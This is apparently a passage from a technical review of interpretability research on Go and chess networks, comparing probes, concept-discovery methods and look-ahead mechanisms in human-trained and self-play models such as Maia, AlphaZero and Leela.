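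For each word, they trained a probe on every layer of each network and on the raw board. They divided the data into ten parts, tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine, and reported the best layer's average score. The score, called ROC AUC, is the chance that the probe gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen position whose comment contains the word than to one whose comment doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

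| Go term | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence of moves | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fuseki | Opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | Repeated capture of the same stones | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Influence | Long-range effect of stones | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Reading | Calculating a sequence of moves | 0.72 | 0.70 |
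| Atari | Threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Empty space surrounded by one player's stones | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Overplay | Overly aggressive move | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Force | Requiring an immediate reply | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Up | Towards the centre of the board | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The probes predicted Go terms significantly better than control words. They also did much better on the trained imitation network than on an untrained copy. Across words, the scores for the two trained networks correlated at 0.97. ELF OpenGo scored higher on 24 of the 30 Go terms, usually by a few hundredths. The scores were equal for four terms, and the imitation network scored slightly higher on two, *fuseki* and *reading*.

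The correlation shows that the same words were easy or hard to predict from both networks, not that the networks represent Go in the same way. "Up" is hard to predict from any network because people often use it without referring to the board, while "pincer" is easy because it describes a fairly simple pattern in a corner. These differences between words would produce some correlation even if the networks had little in common. The 0.97 correlation would be stronger evidence that the networks are similar if the correlation with an untrained network were much lower.

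The labels are also noisy. Reviewers mention things that did not happen in the game and leave out obvious threats to capture. To get cleaner labels, Tomlin and colleagues wrote rules to detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls directly on the board. Their rule for a wall required at least four stones of one colour in a row. The average scores for these patterns were 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the terms in comments. In both networks, the patterns were easiest to read in early layers, and the terms from comments in later ones.

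The terms with the largest differences were *ko*, *eye*, *atari* and *overplay*. Tomlin and colleagues explain the difference for *ko* by the networks' different inputs, which may also explain the differences for *eye* and *atari*. The imitation network's input includes separate information about ko and the number of liberties (adjacent empty points) each group of stones has. ELF OpenGo instead receives part of the game's history.

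The probes predicted the word *atari* less well from the imitation network's activations than from ELF OpenGo's. This is surprising because a group is in atari when it has only one liberty, and the imitation network receives this fact almost directly. The move history may matter more. Reviewers usually comment on the move just played, and ELF OpenGo can tell which move that was, so it could distinguish a new threat, which a reviewer might mention, from an old one. This might also explain part of its small advantage on most other terms. Researchers could test the idea by retraining the imitation network with the same history as ELF OpenGo.

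The input format does not explain *overplay* so easily. Tomlin and colleagues mention playing strength as a possible cause but do not confirm it. To recognise that a move is too aggressive, a player has to see how the opponent could punish it, and ELF OpenGo is much better at this. Strength may also explain why ladders, long chases that can cross the whole board, were easier to decode from ELF OpenGo than from the imitation network, which often misplayed them.

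*Reading* is the term that most clearly refers to a player's thinking, and it is one of the two on which the human-trained network did better. But the gap is only 0.02, and with 30 terms a few gaps of this size could arise by chance. The control word "opponents" also sounds as if it is about people, yet it was easier to predict from ELF OpenGo, which never saw people play, than from the imitation network (0.89 versus 0.85). Tomlin and colleagues think it was the easiest control word to predict because it tends to appear alongside certain Go concepts.

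### Why stronger networks may have clearer concepts

Probes have also found human concepts in chess networks trained on human moves. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* (2026), a cognitive science study, used methods from earlier work on superhuman chess networks to examine networks that imitate players at different skill levels. Simple concepts were easiest to read in early layers and complex ones in later layers. Many concepts were easier to read from the networks that imitated stronger players.

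This trend makes playing strength a confound in comparisons between human-trained and self-play networks. Suppose a probe for king safety scores 0.55 on a network that imitates players rated 1100, 0.65 on one that imitates players rated 1900, and 0.75 on Leela. Leela's higher score may only reflect its greater strength, since the score also rises with strength between the two human-trained networks. The scores therefore don't establish that learning from people makes a network represent king safety less clearly. If an early Leela checkpoint as strong as the 1900 network also scored 0.65, there would be no reason to think that human data made any difference.

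The study suggests that such results could help generate hypotheses about what information people use as they become more expert. Perhaps stronger players pay more attention to king safety, so a network needs a clearer representation of it to predict their moves. But weaker players are less consistent, so their moves are a noisier training signal. A network trained on those moves might learn a concept less clearly even if weaker players think about it just as often as stronger ones. Adding random errors to strong players' moves before training would show how much of the trend could come from noise alone.

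Jiao and colleagues found almost no such trend when they changed the rating given to Maia-2, so the effect may depend on whether one network covers all skill levels.

The trend might reverse for knowledge about people's mistakes. Weak players overlook threats more often, so representing which threats they overlook is more useful to a network that imitates them. A feature that becomes clearer as the imitated players get weaker would be harder to explain by playing strength.

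### Concepts without human moves or self-play

The network that Lomasov and colleagues probed belongs to neither kind. It learned Stockfish's evaluations of positions from human games.

Lomasov and colleagues took their standard chess positions from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 positions that experts sorted by theme. They tested six themes, including control of the centre, open files and pawn advances on each side of the board. Their best type of probe was between 77% and 86% accurate in standard chess. Probes can therefore detect concepts with human names in a network that learned only from an engine's judgements. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023) also used probes to study Stockfish's own evaluation network, and found that the network could detect some threats without search.

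Lomasov and colleagues say that accuracy fell by 10–20% when they tested the probes on Chess960 positions, but their detailed results show a smaller effect. Across the six concepts, each tested with three types of probe, accuracy fell by about 1 to 12 percentage points, with an average of about 8. For control of the centre, which means the same thing in both versions of chess, it fell by only 1 to 5 points.

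The most elaborate probe used the activations for every part of the input together, so it had more information than the simpler probes. But it was only 57% to 67% accurate in standard chess, well below the others, probably because it had too few positions to learn from. This is another reason for caution, because if Lomasov and colleagues had used only this probe, they might have concluded that the network barely represented these concepts.

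They also interpret the lower accuracy in later layers as a shift from human-like to "alien" representations, but the evidence for this is weak. AlphaZero also loses some concepts in later layers, which McGrath and colleagues explain by the network having already used the information. In the networks that imitate people, simple concepts are likewise easiest to read from the early layers. Any network that turns a description of the board into a move may stop keeping some of that description in a simple form.

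### Human concepts and concepts about humans

A human concept can be a fact about the game that people have noticed and named. A fork, for example, is useful because the opponent usually can't save both attacked pieces in one move. This would be true even if no human had ever played chess, and AlphaZero could discover it by losing pieces to forks.

One way to tell the two kinds of concept apart is by where their labels could come from. A program given only the rules can find every fork on a board and, with enough computing power, could work out whether an attack on the king will succeed. But it could not work out how often players rated 1100 miss an attack on their queen.

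By this test, all the concepts McGrath and colleagues probed are about the game, since a program calculates each one from the position. Some involve human judgement, such as how many points Stockfish's programmers gave for an exposed king, but that judgement is about what wins games. A probe for such a concept therefore cannot show by itself that Maia has learned anything about people. A list of human concepts also leaves out anything AlphaZero has learned that people have no name for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) is about this kind of knowledge.

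The labels from Go comments are a borderline case because they depend on what a reviewer thought a weaker player needed to hear. Predicting them perfectly would require some information about reviewers, but the probe can learn reviewers' habits from the comments while the network supplies only the state of the board.

Human concepts could still provide indirect evidence about people, because some facts affect people's play more than a self-play network's. In Hex, for example, people may try to avoid wasting moves on dead cells even when they are winning, so a network trained on human games might represent dead cells more clearly than the self-play agent did. The concept would still be about the game, but the difference between the networks would reflect what people pay attention to. Researchers would have to rule out other explanations, since a self-play agent that lost a little reward for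 every extra move might also learn to avoid dead cells.

### Labels that could reveal knowledge about people

A player's rating is the easiest such label to obtain, and Karvonen has already probed for it. He trained networks to predict the next character in the written moves of 16 million Lichess games, without giving them the players' ratings. He then trained probes on the networks' activations between the 25th and 35th moves to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The best probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network, compared with 69.3% on an untrained copy.

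The larger network must therefore have processed the moves in a way that made the player's skill easier to read. It also seems to use this information. Karvonen calculated the difference between the network's average activations in games by strong players and in games by weak players, then used this difference and a similar direction from the probe to change the network's play. Shifting the activations towards weak play cut its win rate against the lowest level of Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%.

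However, estimating skill may not require knowledge specific to people. A network could predict more mistakes from a player who has lost two pieces for nothing, whether that player is a person or a weak program. A stricter test would use games by people and by weak self-play checkpoints that had similar results against the same opponents. If a probe could distinguish the people from the programs more accurately using a human-trained network's activations than a self-play network's, general skill alone would not explain the result.

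A second possible label is whether the player blundered. Lichess has millions of examples, and an engine can identify the blunders. Researchers could train the same probe on every layer of Maia-3 and Leela-CF, using the same positions. Some positions are difficult for any player, so researchers should choose positions in which a weak self-play checkpoint is about equally likely to blunder. The probe would then have to predict which of these positions are difficult for people in particular.

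A probe could score well on Leela-CF even if the network represents nothing about human blunders. Leela-CF might represent only that a distant bishop attacks the queen, while the probe learns from the labels that people often miss such attacks. Comparing the networks is more informative. Suppose the probe has a ROC AUC of 0.60 on the raw board, 0.68 on Leela-CF and 0.76 on Maia-3. The rise from 0.60 to 0.68 would show that features useful for strong play also help predict human errors. The further rise to 0.76 could come from human-specific information in Maia-3, if two copies of Maia-3 with different random seeds gave nearly the same score and a control network trained on engine moves did not.

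Even this result would have a simple explanation. Maia-3 is trained to give blunders the right probability, so its last layers must contain something close to the answer, and a probe there might only recover the network's output. Success in the middle layers, before the network has computed its move probabilities, would be more informative.

Expected thinking time avoids much of this problem because Maia-3 never learned to predict it. Lichess records how long players take, and Zhang and colleagues showed with Allie that a network trained to predict these times can do so well. If a probe could read them more accurately from Maia-3 than from Leela-CF, Maia-3 might have a general representation of what people find difficult, which it uses to predict their moves.

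Researchers would first have to account for simpler causes of thinking time. They could predict it from the clock, Stockfish's evaluations and how evenly each network spreads its move probabilities, then train the probe only on the variation these factors don't explain. They could also check whether the same direction in Maia-3's activations predicts both long thinking times and blunders. A table of common errors would not require such a link.

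## What AlphaZero represents that human games lack

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for ideas that people already have, whereas Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ones that people lack. They reversed the usual subtraction by starting with a self-play network and removing whatever also appears in human play.

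In one example, White's queen and rooks stand close to Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack there. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and gives Black time to react, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

### From lines of play to a concept

Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a vector, a list of weights on the activations in one layer. To find concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training, they select positions from its own games where two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, prefer different moves.

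In each position, they compare the line of play that AlphaZero's tree search prefers with a line that it rates clearly lower or visits less. Let z_t⁺ be the layer's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z_t⁻ the activations at the same point in the other line. They look for the vector with the smallest total weight, ‖v‖₁, for which

v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every t up to T

The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present, so the concept must be at least as strong at every step of the preferred line. (The condition also needs some margin, because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it.)

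Suppose a layer had only two activations. Over two moves, the preferred line produces (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.5), and the other line produces (0.3, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.7). The vector (1, 0) works, since 0.9 is more than 0.3 and 0.8 is more than 0.4, but (0, 1) does not. If a plan avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses.

A layer has so many activations that many vectors could separate one pair of lines. Schut and colleagues narrow the choice by adding weaker lines that branch off later and by favouring vectors with few nonzero weights. Many of the remaining vectors still describe a single position or something players already know, so the researchers apply two filters.

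### Teaching the concept to another network

The first filter keeps only concepts that another network can learn from examples. For each concept, Schut and colleagues collect more positions in which its vector is stronger along AlphaZero's preferred line, and call these prototypes. The student network is the latest AlphaZero checkpoint that chooses the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They train it to match the finished program's policy on some of the prototypes and test it on the others.

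In the reported examples, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes improved the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play would have. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

However, students taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions than students taught with random positions did. The prototypes may therefore be good training material in general, as well as examples of one concept. Teaching a student one concept and testing it on another would show how much of the improvement comes from learning that concept.

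### The spectral test for novelty

The second filter tests whether a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmaster games through AlphaZero. They put the activations from each layer in a table with one row per position, then calculated the table's rank, which is the number of independent directions needed to reproduce all its rows.

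| Part of AlphaZero's network | Rank for human games | Rank for AlphaZero's games | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 (end of the main network) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 (policy) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

Representing AlphaZero's games takes about 5% more directions in layer 19 and 3% more in layer 23 than representing human games, so Schut and colleagues searched for new concepts in these two layers. The inputs for the two sets of games have almost the same rank, and the researchers take this as evidence that the difference does not come from more varied positions. But input rank mostly reflects separate facts, such as whether there is a knight on a given square. Two sets of games could match on these facts and still differ greatly in how the pieces combine.

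AlphaZero's games can also have a higher rank and still lack directions found in the human games. For example, if the two sets had a combined rank of 9,000 in layer 19, AlphaZero's games would add 1,143 directions to the human set, and the human games would add 731 to AlphaZero's. The published ranks do not show the overlap, but anyone with both tables could calculate it.

To score an individual concept, Schut and colleagues use singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds a table's main directions and puts them in order of importance. Let h₁, …, h_k be the first k directions for human games and a₁, …, a_k those for AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is

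min_β ‖v − Σ β_i h_i‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σ γ_i a_i‖²

Each term is the error left after rebuilding v as well as possible from one set of directions. Because the directions in each set have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the score simplifies to

Σ (v · a_i)² − Σ (v · h_i)²

For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8), with (1, 0) as the only human direction and (0, 1) as the only AlphaZero direction. The score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates survived both filters.

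A positive score means that AlphaZero's directions describe the concept better than the human ones, though perhaps only slightly. In the example, more than a third of the vector's squared length still lies along the human direction. The concept vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which probably makes them easier to rebuild from those games. Extracting vectors from human games in the same way would show how large this advantage is.

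AlphaZero trained on positions from its own games, which could also affect the result. Partly for this reason, Schut and colleagues took the random positions in their teaching test from AlphaZero's games rather than human ones. The novelty test has the same problem, because a network might produce less varied activations for positions unlike those in its training.

A third set of games, played by a self-play checkpoint of roughly grandmaster strength, would show whether weaker play alone could explain the difference.

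### Four grandmasters try to learn the concepts

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts that passed the filters. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on a Lichess blog, names the four participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All are among the world's best players, and Kramnik had already studied AlphaZero's games with McGrath and colleagues.

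Each player received puzzles on a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. In the first phase, they chose a move in every puzzle and explained their thinking. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as a wrong answer.

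| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the numbers are small. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because any whole-number changes that fit these results would have a standard error of at least 0.32. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

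The study had no control group, so the players may have improved for reasons other than learning a concept. The third set of puzzles may have been easier by chance, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. The players may also have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it is less likely with top players because they already look for such moves routinely. A better design would test each player on new puzzles from both concepts they had studied and concepts they had not, since general alertness to strange moves should help with both.

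*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a different doubt with one of its puzzles. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, but the same sacrifice loses without the pawn move.

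Schut and colleagues note that provoking a weakness is a familiar idea. The blog post suggests that grandmasters may know the relevant ideas but miss a critical move several turns later. If so, AlphaZero's advantage in this puzzle would be better calculation, not a new concept. Schut and colleagues, however, think the novelty lies in how AlphaZero combines familiar ideas. When they linked this concept to named ones, the strongest connections included space and recapturing pieces.

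*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test that depends less on calculation. It tests whether a person understands a machine's concept by asking them to predict the concept's value for new examples. A grandmaster could compare two complete lines of play and judge in which one the concept is stronger, without having to find any moves. The correct answer would come from v.

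Such a test should include lines that look very similar. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested whether written rules could distinguish positions that follow a good move from those that follow a weaker one. Some rules from language models worked on the examples but described trivial details, such as a pawn on a particular square. Press and Golubev identified these rules by testing them on positions from games in which a player starts on the good line but later wastes the advantage.

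Fifteen titled players also chose between pairs of explanations without being told which method had produced each one. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time, so even strong players may not describe a concept reliably.

### Comparing games is different from comparing networks

Schut and colleagues write M for machine knowledge and H for human knowledge, and look for M − H, the knowledge that only machines have. In the novelty test, however, H is AlphaZero's activations on human games. The same network processes both collections of games, so the test compares the collections, not two networks.

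Human games are an incomplete record of what people know. A grandmaster might understand a queen sacrifice and reject it, or never reach a position where it works. The test therefore shows what is missing from human play, some of which people may already know.

How people play also changes over time. *Diversifying AI* (2023) notes that professionals changed their style after AlphaZero's games against Stockfish became public, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes game-playing programs as a source of new ideas for experts in Go as well as chess. A concept that looks new compared with human games from 2015 might therefore look familiar compared with games from 2025. Maia-3 trained on recent games, so if it shares a feature with Leela, people may have learned the idea from engines and passed it on to Maia-3 through their moves.

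For human-specific knowledge, the greater limitation is that researchers can't find a feature AlphaZero never formed. If nothing in the network tracks how likely a person is to overlook an attack, running more human games through it won't create such a feature. Those games might reveal directions that AlphaZero's own games rarely use, but these would most likely describe unusual positions rather than the people who reached them.

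Even if AlphaZero had a feature for human oversights, this method would probably discard it, because it keeps only concepts that both separate the lines AlphaZero prefers from those it rejects and help a student choose AlphaZero's moves. Knowing what a weak player will miss doesn't help with either task.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, a grandmaster remarks that engines miss "practical play", which might be an example of H − M, the knowledge that only people have. A person may choose a slightly worse move because it sets problems that an opponent who is tired or short of time is unlikely to solve. AlphaZero learned by playing an opponent as strong as itself, so its training didn't reward learning which problems people find hard.

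### Running both sets of games through Maia

Passing the same two sets of positions through a human-trained network would show whether the difference in rank depends on the network. The original Maia has 4,096 activations in each main layer, a quarter as many as AlphaZero, so the two networks' raw ranks would not be comparable. Researchers could instead calculate, for each network, how many more directions one set of games needs than the other.

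If AlphaZero's games also needed more directions than human games in Maia, they would probably contain more variety that any chess network can detect. If human games needed more, each network might respond in more varied ways to the kind of game it trained on, and the extra directions that Schut and colleagues found would be weaker evidence of superhuman concepts. But human games might also need more directions because Maia has human-specific features, so rank alone could not distinguish between these two explanations.

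Researchers could also adapt the search for concepts to look for knowledge about people. Maia doesn't use tree search, so they would need a different pair of lines to compare, such as the moves people played and the moves Leela would have played from the same position. A vector that is consistently stronger along the human line might represent something that attracts people to those moves. For the teaching test, they would use a self-play network as the student and measure whether the prototypes helped it predict human moves in new positions more than random human games did.

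With Maia-3, researchers would also have to choose a player rating. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) shows that the rating changes which layers contribute most to a move. Giving AlphaZero's games a higher rating would therefore change the activations even if the positions were identical. Researchers should use the same input rating for both sets of games and repeat the test at several ratings.

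These tests would produce candidate features in Maia, but could not show that AlphaZero lacks them. Individual activations in separately trained networks don't correspond to each other, so researchers would have to match features across the two networks on the same positions, for instance with a crosscoder. Researchers outside DeepMind would also have to use Leela and its self-play games instead of AlphaZero's. No one appears to have published this comparison.

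## How a self-play network represents the moves to come

A self-play network faces an opponent in every training game, so it might learn to predict a player's next move without any human data. If it does, finding a similar prediction in Maia would be weak evidence that Maia models people in particular.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, in which Jenner and colleagues looked inside a Leela network for signs of moves it had not yet made. They used the policy without tree search, so any calculation had to happen in a single pass through the network. This version of Leela is a 15-layer transformer with 109 million parameters. Like Leela-CF, it has separate activations for each square of the board, and it learned from the games and searches of an earlier Leela network.

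### Choosing the puzzles

In many positions a network can find a good move by recognising a simple pattern, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where this was unlikely to be enough. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of at least three moves. They counted each side's moves separately, so the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's again. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

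They then ran a tiny Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, on the same puzzles. If it gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%, they discarded the puzzle as too easy. They also required the full network to give each of those moves at least 50%, so that they knew which line to look for inside it. Finally, the tiny network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because otherwise the third move could depend on which reply the opponent chose. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

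These puzzles are not typical. The reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. This usually happens because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. In a comment on his blog post about the study, Jenner said that the mechanisms the team found seem much less common in random positions.

### The player's own next move

Activation patching requires a second position to copy activations from. Jenner and colleagues made one for each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose a change that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly affected the tiny network. In the knight puzzle, such a change might allow Black to guard h4, so the rook could no longer checkmate there.

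The researchers patched activations from the altered puzzle into the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how much each patch lowered the log odds of the winning move. The log odds are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that move.

The altered square mattered most in early layers, and the square where the first move lands mattered most in late layers. Both results were expected, because the altered square is the only difference between the two inputs, and Leela calculates each move's final score from its starting and landing squares. In the middle layers, the landing square of the third move had an unexpectedly large effect. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

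If Leela uses the third move to choose the first, information has to travel between the squares where those moves land. One attention head in layer 12 often carries it. When the researchers set only this head's connection between the two squares to zero, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

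Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. The researchers found 78 heads whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. When the third move put a rook on h4, they blocked the rook heads from moving information from h4 to any square except the rook's current one. Leela could then still represent the move, but not what the rook would do next. In 60% of the puzzles with longer lines, blocking the moved piece's heads in this way lowered the log odds by at least 1.5, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

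A probe given the square where the first move lands could also predict where the third move would land, by comparing that square's activations with those of every other square. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. Together with the interventions, this is strong evidence that in these puzzles Leela represents its own next move and uses it to choose the current one.

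### The opponent's reply

Only the second move is the opponent's, and the evidence that the network represents it is much weaker. Jenner and colleagues found no unusual effect when they patched the square where this reply lands. They checked this on the 17% of puzzles in which the reply and the first move land on different squares, because the two effects cannot be told apart in the rest.

They suggest two possible reasons. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter much, as even the tiny network could usually find it. Alternatively, Leela may represent the reply in a way that this test misses, because the test measures only how much the winning move's odds fall. If Leela stopped representing the pawn capture on g6, for example, it would rate White's knight move no lower, and might even rate it higher.

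Jenner's blog post also mentions an attention head that seemed to focus on the opponent's likely moves. The team never studied it systematically and left it out of the paper.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network does encode the opponent's replies. In puzzles where five moves in a row land on five different squares, probes located both players' moves with high accuracy. But patching the landing squares of the opponent's moves, the second and fourth, again had no significant direct effect. The probes were also less accurate on the fourth move than on the fifth, even though the fourth comes sooner. Probes on an untrained network did better on the second move than on later ones, so the success with the first reply probably comes partly from how easy that move is to guess.

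Leela's activations therefore contain information about the opponent's reply, but neither study shows that Leela uses it to choose a move.

### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz also tested how far ahead Leela looks. Patching the landing square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most types of five-move puzzle. In a set of 2,200 seven-move puzzles, patching the landing square of the seventh move had a small effect, and probes for that move were only slightly more accurate than on an untrained network. Leela's limit seems to be close to seven moves, four by the player and three by the opponent.

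The head in layer 12 also carries information back from these later moves. It responds most strongly when two moves in a row land on the same square and the next lands elsewhere, for example when a player sacrifices a piece, the opponent takes it and the player attacks somewhere else. It responds this way whether the pattern begins at the first, third or fifth move, so Leela seems to reuse the same mechanism at different depths.

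Search compares alternatives as well as looking ahead along one line. To look for such comparisons, Cruz selected puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each, and each move led to a predictable continuation. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles passed all the filters.

Suppose Leela is split between a knight move and a rook move. If it compares the two lines, disrupting what it has stored about the follow-up to the rook move should make the knight move more likely. Cruz often found this pattern, which suggests that Leela does compare them. The size of the effect varied by puzzle type, though, and the four types reported contained only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

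### Calculation or familiar tactics

A reader of Jenner's blog post objected that all this could come from recognising familiar tactics that last several moves. A network might learn that a knight sacrifice on g6 often wins when the king is on h8 and a rook can reach h4. It might then learn the exceptions, such as when a bishop can drop back to h6 and block the check. This network would also need information about h4, so patching that square would affect its choice in the same way. It would differ from a network that calculates only on tactics missing from its training, which the calculating network could still find.

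Jenner replied that memorised patterns and general calculation are two ends of a continuous range, and guessed that Leela lies somewhere in the middle. The attention heads help in many kinds of position, which would be surprising if Leela had learned each tactic separately. Cruz's finding that one head does the same job at several depths supports this view, although Cruz leaves open whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

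The reader proposed an experiment to help test whether a network calculates or relies on patterns. Researchers would train a network both to choose moves and to detect forced checkmates, leaving one tactic out of the checkmate examples but keeping it in the move examples. A network that calculates could still recognise a checkmate that uses this tactic by following the moves it would choose, whereas one that relies on patterns would have no checkmate example to learn from. Jenner thought the network might succeed without calculating, because the two outputs could share most of their processing.

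### Solutions that Leela finds and drops

Even when Leela looks ahead correctly, it doesn't always play the move it has found. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same network one layer at a time. They switched off everything after a given layer and passed that layer's activations straight to the policy output, to see which move Leela would have chosen if it had stopped there. The choices improved with depth, from an Elo rating of about 600 after the first layer to 1670 after the second-to-last and 2270 after the last.

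In some puzzles, however, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output favoured a different move. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved, using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments to test whether the look-ahead had failed in these puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and so did the single connection in layer 12. A probe located the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Part of this gap probably comes from the puzzles themselves, since probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten ones. The look-ahead therefore seems to work normally, and something later overrides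 it.

Of the puzzles in which Leela favors the winning move but then drops it, about 87% involve a sacrifice. In 68%, Leela plays a quiet move instead, one that neither captures nor gives check. In 63%, the winning move is still the top choice until the final step of the last layer.

Sandmann and colleagues used king safety and threat scores from an older version of Stockfish to compare the moves each layer favoured. They calculated how much each legal move would change these scores, then averaged the changes, weighted by the probability each layer gave to each move. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while later layers gave more weight to protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

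The researchers then changed the activations in layer 13 to make Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate, more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 newly missed. Changing the activations in random directions helped much less.

A late preference for safe moves therefore probably causes many of the failures. But the same change let Leela solve about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than restore dropped solutions. It makes Leela play riskier moves, which are often correct in puzzles. The preference for safety may be useful in ordinary games.

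The training target doesn't seem to be the cause either. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in Leela's training on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the winning move an average of 93.1% of its visits. If these positions had appeared in training, the target would have favoured the solution. Leela seems to have learned a cautious habit that works in most positions and applied it to these puzzles, where it fails.

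Leela has a gap between what it computes and what it plays, even though it learned from no human moves. Maia-2 has a similar gap, since it can predict a blunder at a low rating while still encoding the relevant chess concepts. The gap alone is therefore not evidence that it comes from imitating people, who often fail to use what they know. Better evidence would be a gap that appears where people make mistakes and changes with the player's rating.

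### Does looking ahead require a model of the opponent?

*Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes opponent modelling as building models of other agents' beliefs, behaviours and goals. Leela's information about replies could be a simple model of behaviour, but the probes give no evidence that Leela represents what an opponent believes or wants.

Self-play gives a network little reason to model its opponent as a separate player with different habits. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) points out that the opponent in self-play has the same model as the agent. The reply that Leela's own calculations favour is therefore a good prediction of what its opponent will play, and Leela can calculate good moves for both sides without modelling the opponent separately.

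Planning can also develop without an opponent. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a one-player puzzle about pushing boxes to their targets. Some of the network's activations represent future box movements, although on a very large board its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. Evidence that Leela represents its own third move therefore doesn't show that it models another player.

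Leela's encoding of replies may count as general agent modelling, if the term is broad enough to cover predicting a recapture. But each puzzle had one obvious reply, which almost any sensible player would choose, so these experiments don't show that Leela can represent a player who would choose something else. Calculating good moves for both sides is enough to explain the results.

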